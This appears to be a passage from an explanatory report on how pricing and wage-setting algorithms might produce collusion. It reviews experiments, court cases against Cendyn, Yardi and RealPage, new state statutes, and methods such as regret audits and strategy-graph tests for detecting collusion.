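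Raising either algorithm's recommended price by 1 led sellers to raise their own prices by 0.22 to 0.57, depending on the algorithm. But neither algorithm raised the average market price. The harsher one left it unchanged while producing a wider range of outcomes, some of them more collusive. Prices fell in markets where sellers were reluctant to punish unfair behaviour. The gentler algorithm lowered prices overall, because sellers kept undercutting its recommendation and it lowered the recommendation in response.

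In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, prices also ended up lower when participants could override an algorithm's advice. Both experiments suggest that a vendor cannot create collusion just by recommending it. These findings are compatible with the rent study because the laboratory software only suggested a strategy. It provided no forecasts that a seller might want to keep, and no vendor could threaten to withdraw it.

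Whether the freedom to override recommended wages protects workers therefore depends on what happens to managers who use it. A manager who must justify every override, or who could lose access to the software as a result, has less freedom than the contract suggests. Gig platforms leave little room for overrides, since nobody can review the pay for each of millions of short jobs.

### Aggregation, older data and noise

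Publishing only averages makes it harder for employers to monitor each other, but this works poorly in small groups. If a benchmark is the average of two employers' wages, an employer that pays $20 and sees an average of $19 knows that its rival pays $18. With 20 employers, one employer's raise barely moves the median, and nobody can tell who made it.

Using older data delays retaliation, but the delay may need to be long to prevent collusion. By the earlier calculations, collusion could survive a delay of 12 years between two employers and about two years among five. An annual salary survey would be recent enough to sustain collusion in either case if it showed who had raised pay. Using older data is therefore a weak safeguard on its own, but a better one for large groups whose data are also aggregated.

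Neither safeguard helps much if it applies only to what clients see. A vendor could show clients nothing about each other and still use all their current payrolls to calculate its recommendations. To prevent this, a rule would have to restrict the data that go into the model.

In *Too Noisy to Collude?*, Zhang (2025) proposes adding random errors, or noise, to the data before pricing algorithms use them. The idea comes from differential privacy, which blurs individual records but keeps statistics about the whole group accurate. In Zhang's model, each seller knows its own demand and relies on a shared algorithm to estimate its rival's. Collusion develops as the sellers repeatedly move their proposed prices towards an average, and a seller that insists on a high price can raise the others' prices. Noise slows this process. Too much noise makes honest firms misjudge the market, which can also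 harm their customers, so Zhang calculates a range of noise that disrupts collusion while keeping this harm acceptable.

Zhang calls the proposal a heuristic, and it is hard to know how well it would work on pay. The model treats collusion as a process of reaching consensus, so it does not show whether noise would stop employers from detecting and punishing a raise. Random errors also tend to cancel out, so a vendor that received the same $20 wage every week with a fresh error each time could average the reports and recover the true figure. A regulator would need to limit repeated reports or keep the error the same in each one.

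Noise might also encourage employers to pool more data. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) finds that privacy protection can persuade firms to share information they would otherwise withhold, if the platform also offers them useful information of its own. But the noise makes the information firms receive less useful, so customers and firms as a group gain only if the extra participation outweighs that loss.

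Less precise information can even help a cartel if the vendor chooses what to hide. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), colluding sellers are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. If they knew how high it was, they would have to lower their prices at those times. A vendor maximising their joint profit therefore tells them only that demand is above a certain level, and recommends one price whenever it is. Collusive prices are then higher at every level of demand than if the vendor revealed everything.

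A vendor serving several employers could likewise hide from them which weeks were busiest and keep pay flat through those weeks, while still letting it fall when business was slow. A rule requiring vendors to give employers less detail could make this easier, unless it also limited what the vendors knew.

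## What the court cases and statutes cover

Cartel law in the United States and the European Union forbids competitors to coordinate but generally permits low wages that arise without coordination. Suppose two warehouses pay $18 an hour when the Nash wage is $20. If their managers had agreed on $18, the managers could go to prison in the United States. If each warehouse's program had instead learned to stay at $18 because the other would match any raise, the employers would probably have broken no law, although their workers would lose the same $2 an hour. Much of the litigation over pricing software has therefore been about whether competitors who used the same vendor had in effect agreed with each other.

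### The need for an agreement

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 statute against contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, so a plaintiff has to prove both that there was an agreement and that it was unreasonable. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, which means the plaintiff does not have to prove any effect on the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The statute also covers buyers who conspire to pay less. In 1948 the Supreme Court applied it to sugar refiners accused of fixing what they paid beet farmers.

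Conspirators rarely leave written proof, so plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the test in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (available on FindLaw). Plaintiffs must show that the firms behaved alike and that "plus factors" point to an agreement. A plus factor might be a motive to conspire, conduct that would harm a firm unless its rivals did the same, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances.

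Similar behaviour is not enough by itself to prove an agreement, even when each firm knows what the others are doing. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, restated this rule in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw). Firms may watch their competitors and respond to shared market pressures, as long as they decide independently.

The learning programs in most of the simulations do no more than this. Economists disagree about whether such programs learn to retaliate or fail to learn to compete, but neither involves an agreement. Workers could therefore lack a case even if a forced-deviation test proved retaliation. They would have a stronger claim if the employers had agreed to use the programs, or to choose settings that made collusion likely. None of the cases described below concerns independent learning programs, so this conclusion rests on older rulings about human managers.

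European law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids concerted practices, in which competitors knowingly cooperate without an agreement, though firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals do. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system sent the travel agencies that used it a message about a cap on discounts, then applied the cap. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. An employer might be in a similar position if it knew its vendor was capping pay for every client and did not object. The comparison would not extend to two employers whose separate programs react only to each other's advertised wages.

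### Two rulings on the same hotel software

The two leading American appeals rulings on pricing software concern Cendyn products that recommend room rates to hotels. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City filed separate suits against Cendyn and groups of casino hotels. Their complaints had much in common but differed on two important points.

| What the guests alleged | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
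|---|---|---|
| Hotels adopted the software | Between 2004 and about 2014 | Between 2004 and 2018 |
| Hotels accepted its recommendations | 90% of the time, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90% of the time |
| Overriding a recommendation | Required special permission | Required special permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it |
| Software used rivals' confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged |
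| Hotels agreed with each other | Claim abandoned on appeal | Alleged |
| Result on appeal | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Dismissal reversed, July 2026 |

The guests in the Las Vegas case were left arguing that the hotels' separate licences for the software had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. Each licence required the hotel to pay Cendyn and Cendyn to supply the software, but it did not limit how the hotel could price its rooms. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learned from the same firm that guests liked to sleep late, they might all start charging for a later check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others.

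The judges wrote that an agreement among the hotels to follow Cendyn's advice would be illegal, even if the advice was not binding. They added that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and they did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. That question could matter for a staffing app that sets shift rates for competing hospitals without anyone at the hospitals approving them.

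Harrington's models partly support the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, because they give the software vendor no incentive to move average prices unless its clients have agreed to adopt the software. But under less strict assumptions, advice from a common source can weaken competition without an agreement, even if the law does not treat it as a violation. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

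The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures. They said the software analysed each hotel's figures together with its rivals' and uploaded new rates to the hotels' systems several times a day. They also alleged that every hotel knew its competitors were doing the same.

The guests also cited local market figures. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. Casino hotels have an unusual incentive to keep rooms full, because guests also gamble. The Third Circuit thought that a hotel with falling occupancy would normally cut its rates unless it was confident that its rivals would not. A former Cendyn executive had allegedly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the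 bottom".

The trial judge had dismissed the complaint because it "lacks a rim", meaning an agreement among the competitors around the hub. The hotels had adopted the software over 14 years, and the judge found that the complaint did not adequately allege that the software pooled their data. On appeal, the Third Circuit gave more weight to the hotels' continuous use of the software and the later rise in rates than to when each hotel had signed up. It also thought it unreasonable to demand technical details of secret software before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The hotels' freedom to override recommendations did not defeat the claim, because competitors can agree on a price and sometimes depart from it.

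At this stage, judges assume the allegations are true and ask only whether they make an illegal agreement plausible. As Baker McKenzie points out, the ruling does not establish how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law. The case has gone back to the trial court.

The Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" for the Atlantic City hotels' behaviour than collusion, but economists could suggest several. Software that reacts quickly to rivals can raise prices without collusion, as Brown and MacKay showed. Each hotel might also have concluded from using the software that it had been filling rooms too cheaply. The Las Vegas guests complained of such a shift, from filling rooms to maximising profit, and the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in it. These explanations don't make the Atlantic City complaint implausible, but the guests there will need evidence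 from inside the companies to rule them out.

The same inference would be weaker in a labour market. A hospital with monopsony power would hire more nurses at the current wage if it could, but it may leave posts empty for years rather than raise pay for its whole staff. Vacancies alongside flat pay are therefore not good evidence that hospitals have agreed to hold wages down.

The International Center for Law & Economics, whose researchers also criticised the evidence on monopsony, warned the Third Circuit against treating every shared tool as a conspiracy. It asked whether petrol stations that used the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The judges replied that the guests had alleged much more, namely that Cendyn's software collected competitors' private data and returned it to them as recommended prices. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair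 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under which an algorithm probably can't lawfully collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge if a man named Bob couldn't.

In *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers the two rulings compatible. It thinks a claim is much more likely to survive if the software pools competitors' private data. This is a sensible guide for employers choosing a pay tool, but the rulings don't prove that pooling decides the outcome. The Las Vegas guests had also dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, so either difference could explain the result. The firm thinks the Supreme Court might still take up the question.

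### Yardi's source code

A case against Yardi, which also sells rent-setting software, went far enough for a court to examine how the software used its data. Renters in California alleged a "give to get" arrangement, in which landlords gave Yardi their private rents and received recommendations based on their competitors' private rents. The two sides agreed to investigate this allegation first, and Yardi handed over its source code.

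In October 2025 Judge Michael Markman granted Yardi summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. According to the order attached to Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), Yardi's software could not use the rents that one landlord entered to recommend rents to another. It did use some competitors' rents, which Yardi's agents had collected by phoning landlords and pretending to be looking for an apartment. The judge considered this almost the opposite of an agreement to share data. Landlords usually chose three to five comparable buildings for each type of apartment themselves.

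One optional feature did draw on pooled information. It predicted how many apartments would be available in 30 days by applying nationwide weights to a building's own figures. The judge did not regard this as using one landlord's confidential rents to set another's.

The renters then argued that the data did not matter, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common algorithm to beat the market. The judge found no evidence that the landlords had agreed with each other to do this, and ruled that adopting the same software was not in itself a violation. The judge relied partly on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about hotels.

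Yardi has been less successful in a separate federal case in Seattle, which renter McKenna Duffy filed in September 2023. In 2024 the court accepted that competitors can form a conspiracy by each accepting an invitation to a common scheme, and allowed the case to continue. Multifamily Dive reports that in March 2026 the court removed some out-of-state defendants because it had no jurisdiction over them, but kept Yardi and companies with ties to Washington state. In October 2026 the judge largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

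A program's source code can show where its data come from, which economists studying the software from outside can usually only guess. The code is less useful for establishing what landlords said or understood when they adopted the software, so the evidence from landlords could matter in Seattle. The California ruling did not decide whether the software raised rents. Similarly, a pay tool that used only job advertisements could pass Judge Markman's test and still make competing employers' wages more alike.

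### RealPage's settlements

The largest cases against RealPage have ended in settlements rather than findings of liability. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The court found the terms fair to renters but did not decide whether the defendants had fixed rents.

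The sum is less than four months' worth of the $1.26 billion a year that Calder-Wang and Kim attributed to coordination. But their estimate covers every affected apartment, whatever the legal cause of the higher rent, while a settlement also reflects each side's chances of winning and the cost of a trial.

The Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in North Carolina and obtained a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the terms the department announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor.

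These terms restrict both what goes into the model and what clients see, and a rule for pay software would need to do the same. But they bind only RealPage, so other vendors can still argue that their products are lawful.

Several related cases have also moved forward:

- The landlord Willow Bridge settled with the authorities in the North Carolina case, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports.
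- The attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the private settlements bar them from claiming on behalf of residents.
- A jury was due to hear the District of Columbia's case in March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports.

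### Pay surveys, nurses and doctors

The closest pay cases concern salary surveys rather than learning software. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee alleged that 14 oil companies exchanged detailed salary data and used it to hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed under the rule of reason. Under this rule, exchanging pay data is not automatically illegal, but it can be if it suppresses wages. Plaintiffs must define the labour market and show harm to competition in it, which is much harder than proving an agreement to fix pay and relying on the per se rule.

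From the 1990s, American antitrust agencies did not normally challenge a pay survey of health care employers if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five employers, none with more than a quarter of the weight. The agencies withdrew this policy in 2023. By the earlier calculations, a three-month delay would have done little to prevent collusion, so the requirement to combine several employers' data was probably the more useful safeguard.

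Workers at poultry plants brought the largest recent case over pay surveys. They alleged that processors shared detailed pay data through the consultancy Webber, Meng, Sahl and Company and the data company Agri Stats, and discussed wages at private meetings. The defendants settled for a total of about $398 million. Workers at beef and pork plants settled a similar case for about $200 million. In 2022 the Justice Department also sued the consultancy and three poultry companies, which agreed to pay workers $84.8 million.

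These cases are better evidence of how employers may use shared pay data than of how the data alone would affect wages. If the processors did discuss wages in private, as the workers alleged, the surveys may mainly have helped them monitor an explicit agreement. Because of the settlements, no court had to separate the effect of the surveys from the effect of such an agreement.

Agri Stats also compiles reports on meat companies' prices, costs and output, and the Justice Department sued it over them in 2023. That case, too, led to a settlement with limits on data. In private litigation over pork prices, plaintiffs pointed out that each report began by listing the participating companies, so every processor knew who else was sharing data. The federal court in Minnesota still held that using Agri Stats did not by itself establish a conspiracy. A pay vendor that published its client list would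 raise the same issue.

Direct agreements on wages are simpler to prosecute in theory, though the Justice Department lost its first criminal trials. Juries acquitted defendants accused of fixing the pay of physical therapists in Texas and home-care workers in Maine. In April 2025 a jury in Las Vegas convicted a home-care executive of conspiring with competitors to cap nurses' pay between 2016 and 2019, the department's first trial conviction for wage-fixing. The case involved no algorithm, but the verdict is stronger evidence of collusion than any settlement described here, because prosecutors had to prove the agreement beyond a reasonable doubt.

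In a case closer to the question of buyers sharing software, doctors and hospitals accuse health insurers of using MultiPlan, now called Claritev, to underpay them for treating out-of-network patients. MultiPlan collects claims data from competing insurers and recommends how much to pay. The company denies wrongdoing. In June 2025 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the main claims to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The doctors are independent providers, not employees of the insurers, but the alleged scheme has the same structure as one in which hospitals use a common tool to underpay nurses.

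In January 2025, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on business practices affecting workers, which address pay tools. Under the guidelines, agreements to fix wages may be crimes, and employers may break the law by exchanging pay information through a third party or an algorithm. The guidelines explain how the agencies interpreted existing law, and courts do not have to follow them. They also do not remove the need for an agreement, so they offer little help against separate programs that learn to keep wages low.

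Mayer Brown advises companies that the reasoning in the hotel cases could apply to software for hiring and compensation. It reports that in May 2026 a senior Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, promised criminal cases against competitors who coordinate prices through algorithms or language models, saying that "software cannot launder collusion". His statement shows that prosecutors are interested in such cases, but not how a court would decide one about pay.

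None of the cases here alleges that learning programs lowered wages without an agreement. The lack of such cases is poor evidence that this does not happen, because workers rarely know what software their employer uses, let alone what its competitors use, and a lawyer would have little reason to bring a claim the law does not recognise.

### Two new statutes

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pay as well as the prices of goods, because it defines "price" to include compensation paid to employees and independent contractors. It can therefore apply to hospital wages and gig work. The law regulates a "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price.

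AB 325 forbids using or distributing a pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing someone else to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. The law makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law, because a complaint must allege a plausible conspiracy but need not rule out that the firms acted independently.

The definition is not limited to confidential data, unlike the line Mayer Brown draws between the hotel cases. Yardi's software might therefore qualify as a common pricing algorithm for using rents that Yardi's agents had collected by telephone. But the first ban would still require a conspiracy, and Judge Markman found no evidence of one. The second ban could matter more for pay tools. If a vendor threatened to cut off hospitals that paid nurses more than it recommended, workers could argue that this was coercion. A vendor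 that only recommended a low wage would be harder to challenge.

AB 325 would probably not cover tacit collusion between independent programs. Two warehouses that each built their own software would not be using a common algorithm, even if each program tracked the other warehouse's advertised pay.

New York's law, signed in October 2025, goes further but applies only to residential rents. It covers software that collects data from several landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other lease terms, whether the data are public or private. The law treats landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents using such recommendations as having agreed not to compete. This removes the need to prove a separate agreement, which renters failed to do against Yardi in California.

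RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. According to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, a federal judge in Manhattan suspended enforcement in September 2026 while the case continues, after finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win that argument. If RealPage wins, vendors of pay software would probably raise the same objection to a similar law about wages, since a recommended wage is as much speech as a recommended rent.

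### The Uber drivers' data-protection claim

In September 2026, Uber drivers in Europe brought a claim over the company's pay-setting under data-protection law, which does not require collusion. Uber denies the claim.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but must let the person contest the decision and request a human review. The regulation also gives people the right to see their data and get information about the logic behind these decisions.

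These rules suit individualised pay better than cartel law does. A driver's case would depend on how Uber used drivers' data, how much its software decided without human involvement, and whether the effect on drivers was serious enough. The driver would not have to show that Uber had agreed anything with a rival, or that the rival had kept its own pay low. Disclosure in such a case could also help show whether Uber offers different drivers different pay for the same trip, which Kala's records of completed trips could not show.

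A victory for the drivers would not prove that their pay was below the competitive level, because a company can misuse personal data without lowering anyone's pay. A company could also comply with data-protection law and still pay too little. For example, it might use no personal data if it posted one low wage for everyone, based only on its competitors' advertised wages.

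## How wage collusion could be detected

Employers that collude tacitly leave no messages for an investigator to find, so the evidence has to come from their wages, their accounts or their software. Wages are the easiest to obtain, but investigators can rarely use them to distinguish collusion from monopsony power. Better methods require knowing how much workers add to revenue, how workers respond to pay, or what an employer's program would have done in other circumstances.

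### Patterns in wages

A wage screen looks for patterns that collusion would produce, such as pay that is low, is nearly uniform, or moves in step across employers. A union or government agency could run one on payroll records or job advertisements, without access to the employers' pay-setting software.

Looking for the lowest wages is not a reliable way to find collusion. In the two-employer model, employers that collude at a wage of 15 when e is 0.2 pay more than employers that compete when e is 0.3, where the Nash wage is 14.4.

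Uniform pay is weak evidence of collusion. *Colluding Against Workers* (Delabastita and Rubens, 2024) found that the town and the year explained 93 per cent of the variation in miners' wages at Belgian coal mines between 1845 and 1913. Mines in the same town would have paid much the same even if they had competed, because miners regarded the jobs as nearly interchangeable. Varied pay doesn't rule out collusion. *Driving the Drivers*, summarised in the American Economic Association's *Monopsony and Labor Markets* (2024), found that drivers favoured by one ride-hailing company's algorithm earned 8 per cent more per hour than the rest. Two companies could each favour some drivers in this way and still collude on average pay.

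Wages can also move together without collusion. *Identifying Labor Market Power* uses public procurement auctions in Brazil that end at a random moment, so luck decides which of two close bidders wins the contract. Winners grew and raised pay. Competing employers in the same local labour market then raised pay too, mainly when the winner was a large employer. The two-employer model predicts this, since an employer that maximises only its current profit responds to a rival's raise with a raise half as large. A shortage of nurses would also push up pay at every hospital in a city.

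A sudden change in how an employer sets pay, like the changes in pricing that Assad and colleagues found at petrol stations, can suggest when it adopted software. Screening for such changes can help investigators decide where to look, but it can't establish collusion.

### Inferring collusion from production and costs

Delabastita and Rubens estimated how much miners added to revenue and compared it with what the miners earned. Their data cover 227 firms in the provinces of Liège and Namur. Cartels were legal in Belgium at the time, so the researchers could check their results against a known coal cartel, which 27 Liège firms formed in 1897.

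They first estimated how much each input contributed to output. One per cent more labour raised coal production by 0.699 per cent, and one per cent more materials raised it by 0.222 per cent. A mine that paid the full value of both would have spent 0.699/0.222, or about 3.1 times, as much on labour as on materials. If it spent only half that multiple, its miners were earning half their marginal product. In general,

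marginal product / wage = (0.699/0.222) ÷ (spending on labour / spending on materials).

This calculation assumes nothing about whether the mines colluded. To find out, Delabastita and Rubens estimated what the same ratio would be with and without collusion. A mine that employed a share s of local miners would have a ratio of 1 + 1.009s if it acted independently and 2.009 if all the local mines colluded fully. The 1.009 is the inverse of the market-wide labour supply elasticity, which was therefore about 1. A mine that employed a tenth of local miners would pay 91 per cent of marginal product if it acted independently and 50 per cent under full collusion. Delabastita and Rubens measured the degree of collusion by where actual pay fell between these two levels. For a mine that employed every miner in town, the two levels would be the same.

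Miners at the typical firm earned about two-thirds of their marginal product until the 1870s, about 60 per cent in the 1880s and 1890s, and less than half after 1900. Most of the decline before 1900 could have happened without more collusion, but after 1900 pay fell to the fully collusive level. Delabastita and Rubens estimate that the cartel cut both wages and employment by 6 to 17 per cent compared with the partial collusion that preceded it, and by 10 to 25 per cent compared with no collusion. The lower figure in each range assumes that the mines could not influence the price of coal, and the higher figure assumes that they could. The cartel set coal quotas and did not set wages, but mines that produced less coal needed fewer miners and could pay them less.

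The method was slow to detect the cartel and missed weaker collusion. At the 10 per cent significance level, it first rejected the hypothesis of no collusion in 1901, and did so in every later year except 1903. Yet employers' associations had coordinated miners' pay for decades before the cartel, and the ratio of marginal product to wage was 11 per cent higher among their members.

The results also depend on several assumptions. The mines must have had no influence over the price of materials, and must have been able to adjust both labour and materials quickly. New technology must not have made labour less important relative to materials, because a mine that replaced miners with machines would also spend less on labour. This assumption is plausible for mines whose coal seams were too narrow for cutting machines, but less so for a modern employer that automates work while adopting pay-setting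 software. Finally, the model of how workers choose jobs must be right. If miners had stayed in badly paid jobs because finding other work was hard, the method could have falsely indicated collusion.

Delabastita and Rubens used cartel membership to help estimate how miners responded to pay, which somewhat weakens their claim to have detected the cartel without prior knowledge of it. They also report estimates that do not use this information. According to Radboud University, they believe the method could be used in modern labour markets.

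Investigators can also test how employers set pay by observing which offers workers accept. In *Bidding for Talent*, Roussille and Scuderi (2026) used data from an American job-search platform to estimate how workers ranked firms' non-wage benefits, then compared several models of pay-setting. They rejected models in which firms respond strategically to each other. The best-fitting model implied an average markdown of 19.5 per cent, while others implied up to 26.6 per cent. An investigator who chose the wrong model could mistake the difference for collusion. Delabastita and Rubens point out that an earlier version of the test did not include collusion as a possible explanation.

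### Auditing for missed profit

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit that requires no proof of an agreement or retaliation. It tests whether a seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its competitors charged. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the price that would have earned the most in the same periods. The seller's calibrated regret is the average profit it missed by not charging these better prices. A seller whose regret shrinks towards zero is plausibly non-colluding.

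The same audit works for wages. Suppose both employers in the two-employer model pay 5.2 and each earns 1,289.6 per period. If one had paid 12.4 for one period while the other stayed at 5.2, it would have earned 1,548.8. Its regret is 259.2 per period, a fifth of its profit, so it fails the audit. If both pay the Nash wage of 19.6, neither could have earned more by paying a different wage, so both pass.

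The auditor holds the rival's wage fixed, which leaves out any retaliation that a raise would have provoked. An employer therefore fails the audit whether it keeps pay low because it fears retaliation or because its program never discovered that a raise would increase profit. The auditor does not have to decide between these explanations, which economists have found hard to separate in simulations.

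Unlike a wage screen, the audit allows pay to move together. Two hospitals that both pay more at weekends pass if each of their wages was the most profitable at the time. The auditor therefore checks separately whether each wage could have been replaced by a more profitable one. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that charges customers it recognises as having low budgets 0.30 and everyone else a collusive 0.66. No single price would have earned the seller more, so a comparison with the best single price would miss the collusion. Replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60 would have been more profitable, so the seller fails when each price is checked separately.

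### What the audit gets wrong

A lone monopsonist passes the audit however little it pays, because it is maximising its profit. In the two-employer model, both employers also pass when workers' preferences are so strong that the employers no longer compete, even though they then pay at most half of what their workers produce. An employer that offered each worker the least they would accept would pass too. The audit can therefore distinguish collusion from monopsony power, but passing it does not mean that pay is fair.

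Employers can also fail the audit without colluding. If one employer pays 25 out of generosity while its rival pays 19.6, the generous employer could have earned 145.8 more per period by also paying 19.6. Its regret is therefore more than half that of a colluding employer. An audit for wages should probably count only the profit missed by paying too little. Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who price badly will fail, but argue that good algorithms are readily available to any firm that wants to maximise its profit.

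An employer that reacts slowly to its rivals would be harder to judge. In the earlier example, where a slow employer pays 14.4 and a fast one pays 17, the slow one could have raised its profit for one period from 608 to 684 by paying 18.3. It therefore fails the audit, even though the two never colluded, while the fast employer passes. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a seller deliberately sets a high price because it expects others to follow. An auditor could not tell this seller from one that had charged too much out of ignorance.

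The biggest obstacle to auditing wages is that the auditor has to know what a worker's labour is worth. An auditor that is unsure has to accept any plausible figure, which gives the employer the benefit of the doubt. The table shows the regret the auditor would calculate for an employer paying the collusive wage of 5.2 when each worker really adds 30.

| Lowest plausible revenue per worker | Calculated regret per period |
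|---|---|
| 30 | 259 |
| 25 | 110 |
| 20 | 24 |
| 15.6 | 0 |

If workers could plausibly be adding only 15.6, a wage of 5.2 looks competitive and the employer passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem in a simulation of two Q-learning sellers. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if a cost of 0.3 seemed plausible.

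The audit also requires detailed logs. To work out what the employer would have earned by paying 12.4, the auditor needs periods in which the program tried that wage, the number of workers who came, and the probability that the program would choose it. If that probability is 1 in 100, each trial counts 100 times. The original test required the program to have some chance of choosing every permitted option in every period. The refined version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about options the seller did not try. An employer that had only paid the Nash wage would therefore fail, because the auditor would assume it could have paid less without losing any workers.

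The refined test can guarantee accuracy only with an enormous amount of data. If a program in the two-employer model chooses among its 28 wages at random a tenth of the time, then by Hartline and colleagues' formula an auditor would need about 650 billion periods, in the worst case, to be 95 per cent confident of catching collusion at 5.2. Their simulation produced useful estimates from a million rounds, but even that many rounds would take more than a century if wages changed hourly.

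Collusion is also harder to detect in salaried work, because workers may take months to respond to a raise. An auditor who counted only the workers who arrived immediately would underestimate the profit from paying more, so colluding employers could pass the audit.

### Testing the software

If a regulator can obtain working copies of competing employers' programs, it can test them in a simulated labour market. It could repeat Calvano and colleagues' forced-deviation test by making one program raise pay and checking whether the others punish the raise. Finding no punishment would not show that pay was competitive, because Chica and colleagues proved that sellers can also lock in high prices without it.

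*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes recording the price each program would charge in every possible situation and mapping the prices that would follow. With two sellers and three prices, there are nine situations, one for each pair of prices. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to the low price. In a typical collusive equilibrium, almost all of them lead first to a period when both sellers charge the low price, and then back to the high price. A collusive map should therefore have a bottleneck, a single situation through which most routes pass.

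Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested this on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. The size of the bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with the profit gain from collusion, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the most collusive pairs, 223 of 224 situations typically led back through the same one. The regulator doesn't need to know costs, demand or the competitive price. That would be a great advantage for wages, because the regulator wouldn't have to estimate what workers add to revenue.

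But Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress that a bottleneck is not proof of collusion, and they don't say how large it has to be. Programs that cut their prices even when a rival raises its own, like those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, could also create a bottleneck without deterring undercutting. The method also misses grim triggers, because a program that punishes undercutting forever has no route back to the collusive price. It becomes impractical in larger markets too. Two employers with 28 possible wages each face 784 situations, but five face more than 17 million.

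A regulator would need to test programs against the rivals they actually face. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had trained separately, the average profit gain fell from 65 to 14 per cent. A program tested against an unfamiliar opponent could therefore look competitive even if it colluded in the real market. Software can also behave differently during a test, as Hartline and colleagues point out, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal. So the regulator would have to confirm that the employer uses the tested program in practice.

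*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that the source code of a program that learns to collude contains no sign of any intent to do so. Inspecting the code is more useful for checking what the program is designed to maximise and what data it receives. If a program were designed to maximise competitors' profits as well as its employer's, that would be strong evidence of coordination. In the Yardi case, the source code showed where the software's recommended rents came from. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers change prices at different times, whether they collude depends strongly on the information their programs respond to, which is another reason to inspect the inputs.

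Dawid and colleagues suggest checking whether pay-setting programs have features that make collusion more likely, such as training without experience replay. Whether a program uses replay would be worth recording, but the evidence on replay is too mixed to rule out collusion just because a program uses it.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Who could run it, and with what | What it can mistake for collusion | How collusion could escape it |
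|---|---|---|---|
| Wage screen | Anyone with several employers' pay data | Monopsony power, similar jobs, shared changes in demand | Employers vary pay around a low average |
| Production and cost estimates | Researchers or agencies with years of accounts from many firms | Labour-saving technology, search costs | The effect is too small to stand out from statistical error |
| Regret audit | A regulator with one employer's logs and an estimate of what workers add | Poor or generous pay-setting, slow reactions | The employer understates what workers add |
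| Forced deviations and maps of responses | A regulator or court expert with working copies of competitors' programs | Programs that react to any disturbance | Pay stays low without punishment, or the program behaves differently in tests |
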